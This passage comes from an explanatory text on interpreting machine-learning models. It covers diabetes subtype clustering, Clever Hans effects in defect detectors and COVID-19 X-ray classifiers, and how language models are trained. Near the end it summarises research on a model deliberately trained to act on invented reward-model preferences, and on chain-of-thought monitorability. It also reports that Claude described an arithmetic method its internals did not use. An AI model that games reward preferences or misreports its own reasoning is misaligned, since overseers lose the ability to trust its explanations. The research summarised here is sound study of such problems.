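Another approach is to replace the groups with ones that are easier to describe. In 2020 Moshkovitz and colleagues studied *threshold trees*, decision trees that split on one feature at a time and end in exactly k groups. *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes* (Aoki, Hamrén and colleagues, 2021) describes the diabetes groups in nearly this way. It first separates people with high insulin resistance, then those with high blood sugar among the rest, and finally divides the remainder by age at diagnosis.

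A tree is simple, but its groups are measurably less compact than those of k-means. On the rescaled data, the question "Older than 50?" would put the invented patient in B, which adds 2.44 to the sum of squared distances if the centres stay fixed. If the best grouping of 20 patients had a sum of 20 and the tree misplaced only this patient, the sum would rise by about 12 percent. The question "BMI above 31?" would put this patient in A but misplace others. For example, someone aged 42 with a BMI of 30 is closer to A but would go into B.

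Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that, for two groups, some single question always keeps the sum within four times the best possible. For k groups, their algorithm keeps the sum within a multiple of the best that grows roughly as k². In 2021 Gamlath and colleagues reduced this multiple to roughly k times the square of log k, and proved that in the worst cases it must grow at least in proportion to k for any tree. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues reduced it to roughly k log log k, which is close to that limit. These guarantees cover even the worst-case data, so a tree for real patients may come much closer to the best possible sum, which anyone can check by computing both sums.

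The tree explains every assignment exactly if a clinic uses it to assign patients. If the clinic still assigns them with k-means and only shows them the tree, the tree is a surrogate model and will mislead some of them.

#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is easy to find when the centres are fixed. On the rescaled data, the invented patient would be assigned to group B if their BMI were 31.5 or if they had been diagnosed at 61. The patient can't change their age at diagnosis but could lower their BMI, although being assigned to another group doesn't give them that group's average risks.

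Mori and colleagues' 2026 review describes two women, both 58 at diagnosis, with the same blood sugar and the same HOMA estimates. One has a BMI of 30.0 and belongs to the age-related group. The other has a BMI of 30.5 and belongs to the obesity-related group. The half-point difference in BMI faithfully explains why they are in different groups, but it is so small that it is also a good reason to give the difference between their groups little weight.

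#### Training a classifier on the groups

Researchers can also use the group numbers as labels, train a supervised model to predict them, and explain that model with Shapley values or another standard method. This can show which measurements best distinguish the groups the clustering produced. The approach can be useful when the original method is hard to inspect, or when a hospital lacks some of the measurements and must estimate a patient's group from the others.

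The result explains the surrogate classifier, which may use different features from the clustering. For instance, BMI and insulin resistance tend to rise together, so the classifier might rely on only one of them where the clustering used both. A surrogate is hardly necessary for k-means, since the cluster centres already give the exact rule for assigning patients to clusters.

High accuracy can also be misleading here, because the labels were calculated from the same features the classifier receives. A flexible enough classifier will reproduce almost any grouping, including an arbitrary division of patients who form no natural groups. An accuracy of 99 percent would show that the classifier had learned where the borders are, but not why they are there, why there are four groups, or whether the groups correspond to different diseases.

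### No clustering method has every desirable property

One might hope to settle such questions by using the right clustering method. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who later worked on the fairness theorem about credit scores, proved that three reasonable demands on a method conflict. A clustering method, in this theorem, is any rule that takes the distances between at least two points and returns a grouping. The demands are:

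- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the grouping.
- *Richness*: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together, or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart, or stay put, the grouping doesn't change.

No clustering method can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put every patient in a separate group, and another makes it put them all in one group. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance in it becomes greater than the corresponding distance in the first. By scale invariance, the method must still put all the patients in one group. But since the patients are all farther apart than in the first set, where each had a separate group, consistency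 requires the method to keep them separate, which is a contradiction.

A method that always returns four groups lacks richness, since it can never return three groups or none. Kleinberg also showed that k-means can violate consistency. Scale invariance does not help with the invented patient, because it concerns multiplying all distances by the same number, whereas dividing age by 12 and BMI by 4 changes the distances by different proportions.

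The theorem implies that choosing a clustering method means choosing which property to give up, and the patients' data cannot determine which one. A full explanation of the diabetes groups has to include that choice, along with the features, the scale and the decision to use four groups. The theorem doesn't show that clustering is pointless, and some researchers doubt that consistency is a fair requirement, since moving points may create new groups inside an old one. In 2008 Ben-David and Ackerman showed that similar requirements are compatible when applied to a measure of how good a grouping is instead of to the method that produces it.

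### Did clustering discover kinds of diabetes?

Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it exists in nature whether or not anyone has named it. Gold is a standard example. In *On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning* (2023), David Watson argued that clustering provides a data-driven way to discover natural kinds, but warned against relying on it uncritically. Tom Sterkenburg disputed the connection between clustering and natural kinds in a published commentary on the paper.

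The groups depend heavily on what people put into the analysis. A supporter of Watson can point out that nobody told the algorithm where to draw the boundaries, and that similar groups have since been found in several countries. Borderline patients need not count against the groups either, since some philosophers think a biological kind is a bundle of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, and such a kind can have unclear boundaries.

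K-means divides any data into four groups when it is set to find four. Aoki and colleagues tested how far this might explain the diabetes groups. They generated 100,000 virtual patients from a single smooth distribution that contained no groups, but kept the known correlations between the measurements, such as the tendency for blood sugar to be higher in people diagnosed younger. K-means largely reproduced the four familiar groups. In real trial data, three of the measurements formed a dense cloud shaped like a pyramid with four corners, and k-means placed one group near each corner.

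The simulation shows that the groups could appear without separate diseases behind them, but it does not show that this happened in Scania. Mori and colleagues note that Aoki's figures came from people who already had cardiovascular disease and had lived with diabetes for almost nine years on average.

Replication is weaker evidence for the four groups than it first appears. The 2026 review cites a survey by Varghese and colleagues of 43 attempts, many of which assumed there were four groups, either by assigning new patients to the Swedish cluster centres or by running k-means with the number of groups set to four. Only 18 let the number vary, and seven of those found the original four groups. Four of the 18 lacked the HOMA estimates, which seem essential for identifying the insulin-resistant group. A Danish study that used the same variables found three groups.

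Genetic data provide a more independent test because they weren't used in the clustering. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a well-known gene variant linked to type 2 diabetes was associated with three of the four groups but not with the insulin-resistant one. Of the 77 variants they compared, only this one differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. This suggests that diabetes in the insulin-resistant group may have partly different causes. However, even if the disease varied smoothly, any division of patients by insulin production could create groups that differ in the genes that affect insulin production.

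There is stronger evidence for some rare forms of diabetes than for the clusters. Each of these forms comes from a known genetic fault that a laboratory can identify, and doctors can choose treatment accordingly. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they could not yet claim that the clusters had different causes or that their classification was the best one. The sceptical view therefore seems right about what clustering alone can establish, though Watson's view seems reasonable as an account of how a search for kinds might begin.

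### What a mistake could mean without labels

A diabetes group can't be proved wrong by checking it against recorded answers, because its members are simply the people the algorithm put there. Labels taken from another source can mislead, as Kauffmann and colleagues showed by clustering messages from 20 online newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity score of 45 percent. Yet the highlighted words showed that the algorithm had grouped two messages from different newsgroups because both discussed evidence, courts and warrants. The grouping made sense by subject, at least in the examples they chose to show.

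Clustering can produce mistakes even when there are no correct labels to compare against. K-means can stop at a grouping that is worse by its own measure than another it could have found. The data can also contain measurement errors. The antibody tests in the Swedish study detected between 62 and 88 percent of positive samples in standard checks, so some people with autoimmune diabetes were probably sorted into the other four groups.

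Clusters can also be tested for stability. Ahlqvist and colleagues resampled their patients 2,000 times, clustered each new sample and compared the new groups with the original ones using *Jaccard similarity*. This is the number of patients in both versions of a group divided by the number in at least one. If two versions have 100 members each and share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. Every group's average similarity was above 0.8, and researchers usually regard a group with an average above 0.75 as stable.

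Stable groups may not be real, though. If patients formed one long, featureless oval, k-means with two groups would split it across the middle nearly every time. Groups that are stable in one population can also transfer poorly to another. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) found groups resembling the Swedish ones among about 4,000 people in a drug trial. But when they assigned the same people using the Swedish cluster centres, only 58 percent were placed in the group of the same name.

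A stable group can still include people who don't clearly belong to it. In *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, Mori, Zaharia and colleagues (2025) converted each person's distances from the four cluster centres into percentages that add up to 100, with closer centres getting higher percentages. Among 859 Germans with recent type 2 diabetes, the median percentage for the assigned group was 48.8. Someone equally close to all four centres would have 25 percent for each. One person in the age-related group had 97 percent, while another, diagnosed at 40, had only 34 percent. These percentages measure closeness, not the chance that a patient truly has a certain disease.

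Assignments were least certain in the two "severe" groups, which matter most for treatment. This may be partly because the German study excluded people with very high blood sugar. Only 18 of its participants were in the insulin-deficient group. According to the 2026 review, almost a quarter of participants in the German study changed group within five years. Weight loss or better blood sugar control can be enough to move someone to another group, since treatment aims to change some of the measurements that define the groups.

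### Testing the groups against what happens to patients

Later outcomes can show whether a grouping is useful, and the Swedish groups have predicted them fairly well. Asplund, Thangam and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidities and mortality in subgroups of adults with diabetes*, followed 19,076 people for up to 14 years. Compared with the age-related group, the insulin-resistant group developed kidney failure at 3.4 times the rate and the insulin-deficient group at 2.9 times the rate. These two groups and the obesity-related group also had death rates 44 to 52 percent higher than the age-related group, even after adjustment for age, smoking, blood pressure and other established risks.

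Other populations don't always show the same pattern. *Insulin-deficient diabetes subtype is linked to higher rates of kidney disease* (2026), which used national surveys in Chile, found the insulin-deficient group especially vulnerable, whereas the insulin-resistant group is prominent in Sweden. The paper lists differences in blood sugar, metabolism and demographics between the two countries as possible reasons.

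A difference in outcomes is weak evidence that the groups are distinct diseases. If researchers split patients by age alone, the older half would have more deaths, but nobody would call the halves two diseases. The groups are calculated entirely from the measurements, so they add no information. A fairer test would compare how well doctors predict outcomes using the groups with how well they predict them using the measurements themselves.

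Dennis and colleagues ran that comparison with data from two large drug trials. In the table, R² is the share of variation between patients that each method explained.

| What they predicted in the first trial | R² using the groups | R² using simple measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of blood sugar from year 1 to year 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis alone) |
| Onset of chronic kidney disease | 0.01 | 0.18 (kidney function at the start) |
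| Response to metformin | 0.15 | 0.35 (sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c) |
| Response to sulfonylureas | 0.20 | 0.33 (the same four) |
| Response to thiazolidinediones | 0.17 | 0.32 (the same four) |

(The last three rows are types of drug that lower blood sugar.)

The drug results are the most informative, because the four simple measures were all used to make the groups. A model that used these measures directly did better than the groups, even without the HOMA estimates. The researchers then checked both methods in the second trial. Patients who happened to receive a drug suited to their group had HbA1c 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than patients who received a less suitable one. When the simple measures were used to judge which drug was suitable, the difference was 3.9 mmol/mol.

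The kidney comparison is less fair to the groups. Kidney function would be expected to predict kidney disease, and it was not one of the Swedish measurements. The trials had also excluded people whose kidneys were already impaired, many of whom might have belonged to the insulin-resistant group. But the result raises a question about the original finding, because Ahlqvist and colleagues did not know how many patients already had kidney damage at diagnosis. When Dennis and colleagues adjusted for initial kidney function in the first trial, they found no evidence that the groups differed in how soon kidney disease appeared.

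According to the 2026 review, only one trial has been designed to compare treatments between the groups. Dwibedi, Ekström and colleagues gave people in the insulin-deficient and insulin-resistant groups either semaglutide or dapagliflozin, two newer diabetes drugs. Semaglutide lowered blood sugar more than dapagliflozin in both groups, by 8.6 and 7.8 units of HbA1c, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Continuous measurements such as BMI and insulin resistance were more informative than group membership about who would benefit. Anders Rosengren worked on both this trial and the 2018 study. The trial lasted only six months and looked mainly at blood sugar, while supporters of the groups are more interested in preventing heart and kidney disease.

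Supporters of the groups also argue that one group name gives a doctor a rough idea of many risks at once, whereas each outcome needs its own prediction model. In a reply cited in the review, Ahlqvist and colleagues say that the groups give "a more holistic view of type 2 diabetes". They also think that most patients are affected mainly by one disease process, even though several overlap. Others compare the disease to a painter's palette, on which each patient is a different mixture. If the palette view is right, the group names will fit patients near the cluster centres but be misleading for many of the rest.

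Mori and colleagues conclude in the review that groups are useful for studying how the disease works, and prediction models for choosing treatment. John Dennis, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop its main example of such a model, which uses nine routine measurements to predict how a patient's blood sugar will respond to each of five types of drug. The model recommends the same drugs for the two women whose BMIs of 30.0 and 30.5 put them in different groups. But it was built from British medical records, where doctors had chosen each patient's treatment, so it calls for some of the same caution as the pneumonia model. In clinical trials, following its recommendations produced less than half the benefit found in those records.

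## Unsupervised models for factory defects and chest X-rays

In factory inspection and medical imaging, people often train a model without labels and then test it on cases with known answers. This kind of test wasn't possible for the diabetes groups, but a model can pass it for a bad reason.

A model shows the *Clever Hans effect* when it reaches a correct output by relying on an irrelevant cue. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that appeared to solve arithmetic problems in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed his ability. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans failed because he had been reading subtle cues in the questioner's posture. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier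 that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Ordinary testing tends to miss the effect because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the test data often contain the same cue as the training data.

Most research on the Clever Hans effect has concerned supervised models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for it in models trained without labels, including one that detects factory defects and one for medical images. Their paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

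### How far a part is from normal

The factory experiment used MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. The training photographs show only good items, while the test photographs also include defective ones. Defects are rare and varied, so developers usually train a model on good items alone and have it score how unusual a new item looks.

The simplest model in the study, D2Neighbors, compares a new photograph x with the normal photographs u₁ to u_N, pixel by pixel. Its anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared distances:

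o(x) = −(1/γ) log[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ]

A soft minimum depends mostly on the smallest distances, and γ sets how heavily it weights them. If γ is 1 and three normal photographs are at squared distances of 4, 5 and 20, the score is 4.79.

Kauffmann and colleagues explain a score by working backwards from it with layer-wise relevance propagation, as in the work on clusters. They first divide the score among the normal photographs, giving most of it to the closest ones. In the example, the photographs at 4 and 5 get 3.50 and 1.29, and the one at 20 gets almost nothing. They then divide each share among the pixels, in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel.

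The resulting map shows where the new photograph differs from normal ones, but not how. A broad stain changes the brightness gradually across many pixels, while grain changes it from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform, a standard calculation, rewrites an image as a sum of patterns ranging from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). The researchers place this transform and its inverse in front of the model. The two cancel out, so the score stays the same, but the researchers can now divide it among frequencies as well as pixels.

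For example, suppose each image has only two pixels. If the new image has brightness values 8 and 6, and the only normal image has 5 and 5, the differences are 3 and 1, so the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10.

| | Low frequency (what the pixels share) | High frequency (contrast between them) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

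Smoothing the new image so that both pixels have brightness 7 removes the high-frequency component. The differences become 2 and 2, and the squared distance falls to 8. With a threshold of 9, the factory would reject the part using the original image but accept the same part using the smoothed one.

### Better photographs, more missed defects

D2Neighbors did surprisingly well on five of the 15 categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), with an F1 score above 0.9 on each. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are defective with the share of defective items that the model flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. The pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the anomaly score came from elsewhere in the image. The frequency analysis showed that much of that part came from fine detail such as wood grain, toothbrush bristles and the lettering on capsules.

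The model takes small images, so software has to shrink the photographs. The original method used only the nearest pixel, which left the images grainy. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a factory switching to a method with antialiasing, which smooths out the grain. The model's average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, although the products were the same.

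The researchers also trained versions of the models on blurred images and blurred the test images in the same way. PatchCore, in the second row, is a more sophisticated detector that compares small image patches using features from a pre-trained neural network.

| Average F1 | Original resizing | New resizing | Original resizing, blurred | New resizing, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
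| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Blurring is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it removed nearly all of the damage, which is good evidence that reliance on fine detail caused the failure. However, the experiment covered only one change in the images and only the categories on which D2Neighbors had done well.

The threshold probably contributed too. Smoothing lowered the anomaly scores, so fewer defective items reached a threshold that suited the grainy images. If the scores of good and defective items fell by similar amounts, a lower threshold would have recovered some of the lost performance. A factory that changes its image software therefore needs to recheck its threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.

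### Unusual compared with what?

An item can be unusual only relative to a reference set. For D2Neighbors, people chose that set when they decided which photographs showed normal items. If they added photographs of speckled pills, specks would raise the score less. Changing the reference set changes the score itself, whereas the bank could change the baseline of a SHAP explanation without changing the applicant's score.

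Many anomaly detectors use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learns from mostly normal records, it rebuilds unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the total squared error, Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature i. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a search for drug abuse in prescription records. A 30-year-old man with no other illnesses, who was recently in a car accident, gets a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The paper's method first finds the features with the largest errors, such as the amount of the drug. It then uses SHAP to find which other features pushed the rebuilt amount away from the real one, and which pushed it closer.

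This explanation depends on two reference sets, the records that trained the autoencoder and the background records that SHAP uses for comparison. It can show that the amount is unusual for such a patient, but that isn't evidence of abuse, and the accident may well be an innocent cause. Antwarg and colleagues acknowledge that some outliers are merely rare rather than interesting.

### What makes two images similar

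The X-ray experiment concerned similarity. A neural network can turn an image into a *representation*, a list of numbers that other models then use in place of the image. Developers often train one large network, called a *foundation model*, to produce representations for many later tasks. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a person, but people can compare two lists by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

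y(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

Here Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are the representations of the two images, and y is their similarity. Printed text in one image can make the two similar only if the other image has something that matches it. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces BiLRP, a method that attributes the similarity to pairs of features, one from each image.

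Suppose a very simple network records only the amount of printed text, t, and of shadow on the lungs, s, and represents each scan as (2t, t + s). Scan A has t = 1 and s = 1, and scan B has t = 1 and s = 2. Their representations are (2, 2) and (2, 3), so their similarity is 4 + 6 = 10. Multiplying out the formula divides the 10 among four pairs:

| | Text in B | Shadow in B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A | 5 | 2 |
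| Shadow in A | 1 | 2 |

Half of the similarity comes from the text that both scans contain. Erasing the text from A alone would reduce the similarity to 3.

For a deep network, BiLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each number in the two representations, multiplies the results for one image by those for the other, and adds up the products. In some networks, the resulting credits add up exactly to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network that had learned to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. They knew the right pairs, and BiLRP did better than three simpler methods. In one pair of photographs, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of the first picture, although they had expected the two large animals to match. Other researchers have since extended BiLRP to text, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity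 Explanation* (2025).

### COVID-19 and the text on the scans

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of people with COVID-19, so they often combined them with older collections. Kauffmann and colleagues did the same, starting with 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative because they were made between 1992 and 2015. They added a more varied set of 535 scans from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive and 193 negative. They used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to convert all the scans into representations, then trained a simple supervised classifier on them.

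The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6 percent. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly. On the GitHub scans, its balanced accuracy was 75.2 percent, and it misclassified 10 of the 25 negative scans (40 percent) as positive. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 61 percent, but even 21 percent would be a serious problem in a clinic.

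BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to text and other markings printed on the images. Relevance maps showed that the classifier also used markings, usually in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID-19. The markings on the negative GitHub scans differed from those on the NIH scans, which made up most of the negative training examples, so the classifier had little basis for grouping the GitHub scans with the other negatives. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a finding that some models detected COVID-19 just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the images.

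### Does a highlighted cue show what the model used?

An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) casts doubt on maps of this kind. In *Feature salience*, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, as shown by the drop in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer indicated the animal.

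But five attribution settings, including two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation with the parameters of the 2019 horse study, highlighted the watermark whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how much credit that area got, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter.

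Clark and colleagues did not test BiLRP, but it is built from the same method, so the printed text on the X-rays might have stood out partly because it has sharp edges. Some other results in the Clever Hans study count against this. For two photographs of garbage trucks with a logo in the corner, BiLRP highlighted the logo when explaining CLIP, the general foundation model from which PubMedCLIP was adapted. It highlighted the truck when explaining two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. A method that only found edges should have given more similar maps for all three models.

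Kauffmann and colleagues also added a logo to photographs of every type of truck. The accuracy of a classifier that used CLIP's representations fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, and more than half of its errors were "garbage truck". When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the photographs with logos returned to 85.0 percent. They report no such test for the X-rays, so the evidence that the model relied on printed text there is weaker.

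### Explaining a representation without a class

BiLRP needs two inputs, whereas *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) is about explaining the representation of a single input. With a supervised model, one can choose an output such as "COVID-19" and ask which features raised it. But a representation may consist of hundreds of numbers, none with a name, so there is no obvious output to choose.

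Their solution is to keep the original representation f(x) fixed and measure how well the representation of an altered input x̃ matches it:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃)

Because g is a single number, SHAP and many other attribution methods can explain it. For scan A in the simple example, g is 6t + 2s. Compared with a blank scan, the text gets a credit of 6 and the shadow a credit of 2, and the sum, 8, is A's similarity to itself. More generally, for methods whose credits add up to the output,

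Σ bᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

where bᵢ is the credit for feature i and b₀ depends on the baseline. The credits identify the features that shaped the representation, but they can't show whether those features would help with a diagnosis.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the method by replacing the pixels it credited most, which changed the representation much more than replacing random pixels did. They also used it to compare networks that had learned from the same handwritten digits to rebuild an image, remove noise, fill in missing parts or name the digit. The correlations between the networks' maps were only 0.31 to 0.44. The network that learned from labels differed from the others about as much as they differed from one another.

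### The learning method or the data?

In supervised learning, the Clever Hans effect usually comes from accidental patterns in the data, such as the tag on the horse photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning it comes less from the data and more from the model and the way it learns. The digits experiment supports this somewhat, because changing the task alone changed which pixels mattered. But the pixels that matter can differ between networks even when none of the networks is flawed.

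*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a stronger argument in the case of anomaly detection. It studied three types of detector, one of them closely related to D2Neighbors. As the number of pixels grows, the distances between images become more similar. The detector then mostly measures how far an image is from the average normal image, so ordinary wood grain can outweigh a few small holes. More photographs of good wood would not solve this, and the paper makes the same point about the horse Clever Hans, who could not have learned arithmetic from any number of worked examples.

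A test with photographs of fish also suggests that the problem comes from the training method. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching altered versions of the same photograph, including different crops. In photographs of people holding fish, both models represented mainly the people, perhaps because a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match two crops. On a set of photographs that all included people, adjusted so that a person's presence no longer hinted at the kind of fish, accuracy with BarlowTwins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent. The accuracy of a fully supervised network fell less, from 86.2 to 84.2 percent.

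The claim is less convincing for COVID-19. All the positive scans came from GitHub, while the NIH supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative scans used for training. Learning the markings that distinguish the two collections would also have helped a supervised network, and the study includes no fully supervised network for this task. The comparison of CLIP with SimCLR has a similar problem, because the two models differ in both their data and their method. CLIP learned to match images with captions from the internet, where reading the text in a picture often helps, whereas SimCLR learned from images alone.

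### How later models inherit a flaw

The formula for the COVID-19 classifier shows how a flaw in a representation can affect a diagnosis:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ [Φ(x) · Φ(xᵢ)] + θ

The output is a sum of the new scan's similarities to the training scans xᵢ, weighted by αᵢ, plus a constant θ. If those similarities depend on printed text, the diagnosis can too. Training uses the labels to set the weights, so it could reduce the influence of text, but only if text predicted the labels poorly. Text predicted them well in the combined COVID-19 data.

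PubMedCLIP appears to have inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD. A similar problem affects foundation models for microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that they all strongly represented which medical centre an image came from. It traced later models' errors about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same centre.

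*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that training such foundation models further on labelled diagnoses improved results on data unlike the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the foundation model itself, because otherwise developers must repeat the repair for every new task.

### Who could have noticed?

Comparing the COVID-19 results for the two collections would have revealed the 40 percent error rate, but this would have required labels and a record of where each scan came from. BiLRP required neither, though someone had to look at the maps and recognise that printed text is not a sign of disease. That is easy for a person, but the model could not have learned it from the unlabelled scans.

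The 2020 paper on anomaly detection tried to measure the problem automatically with a "Clever Hans score", which is a detector's accuracy minus how closely its explanations match the real defects. For toothbrushes, one detector scored 96.4 out of 100 for accuracy but only about 20 for matching the defects, which gave it a Clever Hans score of 76.0. But someone first had to outline every defect by hand, so the method needs more detailed labels than an ordinary test.

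Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans by changing something that should have made no difference to arithmetic, without examining how the horse worked. A factory could similarly resize the same unlabelled photographs in two ways and count how often the model's verdict changed. Many changes would reveal a problem, but without labels the engineers wouldn't know which verdict was right. They would also have to think of testing the resizing method.

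### Irrelevant for what purpose?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the Clever Hans effect as the use of "unintended cues to solve a task". *All I Hear is Noise* similarly contrasts irrelevant features with what the model was intended to learn. Both definitions depend on what people intended. In supervised learning, the target records at least part of that intention, but an unsupervised model has no such target.

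Whether a model's reliance on printed text or wood grain is a flaw depends on the system in which it is used. Printed text was useful for the task on which CLIP trained, and it would help a hospital archivist find scans with the same markings. A timber merchant might want a detector that reacts to unusual grain. Similarly, the asthma pattern was a problem for doctors but not for an insurer.

Eberle and colleagues had to choose which kind of similarity to measure when they compared astronomical tables in textbooks from the 15th to the 17th centuries, because two tables can resemble each other in their numbers, style or layout. They wanted to compare the numbers, so they built a network that detects pairs of neighbouring digits. Using BiLRP, they confirmed that this network matched digits and found that a general image network also matched the tables' borders.

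Missing more defects when the photographs improve is a fault for anyone who wants to find defects, which is presumably why people install a defect detector. A defender of the Clever Hans study could call it a fault whatever the purpose, but faults in a foundation model depend more on the purpose because its users have more varied aims. Removing CLIP's text-sensitive parts made it better at classifying trucks with logos, but would probably make it worse for someone searching for photographs of shop signs.

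## How a language model's answer can be explained

Language models such as Claude and GPT are neither purely supervised nor purely unsupervised, because their developers train them in stages that use different kinds of learning. They answer in text, so a user can ask them for their reasons, which was not possible with the pneumonia model or Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The reply may sound sensible but not match how the model produced the answer.

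### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Training minimises the average of

−log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability the model gave it, based on the tokens before it. If the text continues "36 + 59 =" with "95" and the model gave that a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. With a probability of 0.1, it would be 2.30. This is self-supervised learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that other methods mostly harness it. People still decide which websites, books and computer code go into the collection, and what to filter out.

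A pretrained model only continues text. Given the question "What is 36+59?", it might produce another quiz question. In the second stage, developers therefore use supervised learning to train it on requests paired with good responses. Whoever writes or selects these examples decides what a good response looks like, including its length and whether it includes the working.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a *reward model* trained to predict people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's answer to a sum with the correct total. People write the instructions for the raters and decide what the program counts as success. Developers also use this stage to train reasoning models, which write out their working, called a *chain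 of thought*, before their final answer.

The choice of what to reward in training can affect how well a model's reasoning explains its answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding the chain of thought might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They think that rewarding only the final answer for looking good could have a similar effect, because some of the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer.

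Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have odd habits. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on some of these preferences. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the parts of the network that represented the supposed preferences, the answer changed to "vegetables". But most of the influence towards chocolate came through other parts, which suggests that the later training had also taught the model a direct habit of mentioning it.

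A model's answer also depends on choices people make when they use it. The company running a chatbot usually adds instructions that the user doesn't see, and the user adds more. Software often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and someone sets how much chance affects the output. After the same odd model had listed some top law schools, the researchers sampled 50 continuations. Of these, 42 percent included a reminder to call the emergency number 9-1-1, and 56 percent included encouragement to vote. A full explanation of why one user got the 9-1-1 reminder would therefore have to include the random sampling.

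### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave the prompt "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. It answered "95". The instruction explains why the model showed no working, and the later training stages explain why it answered instead of adding another question, but neither explains why it gave 95 rather than 85.

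The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9.

Their trace of the network instead showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

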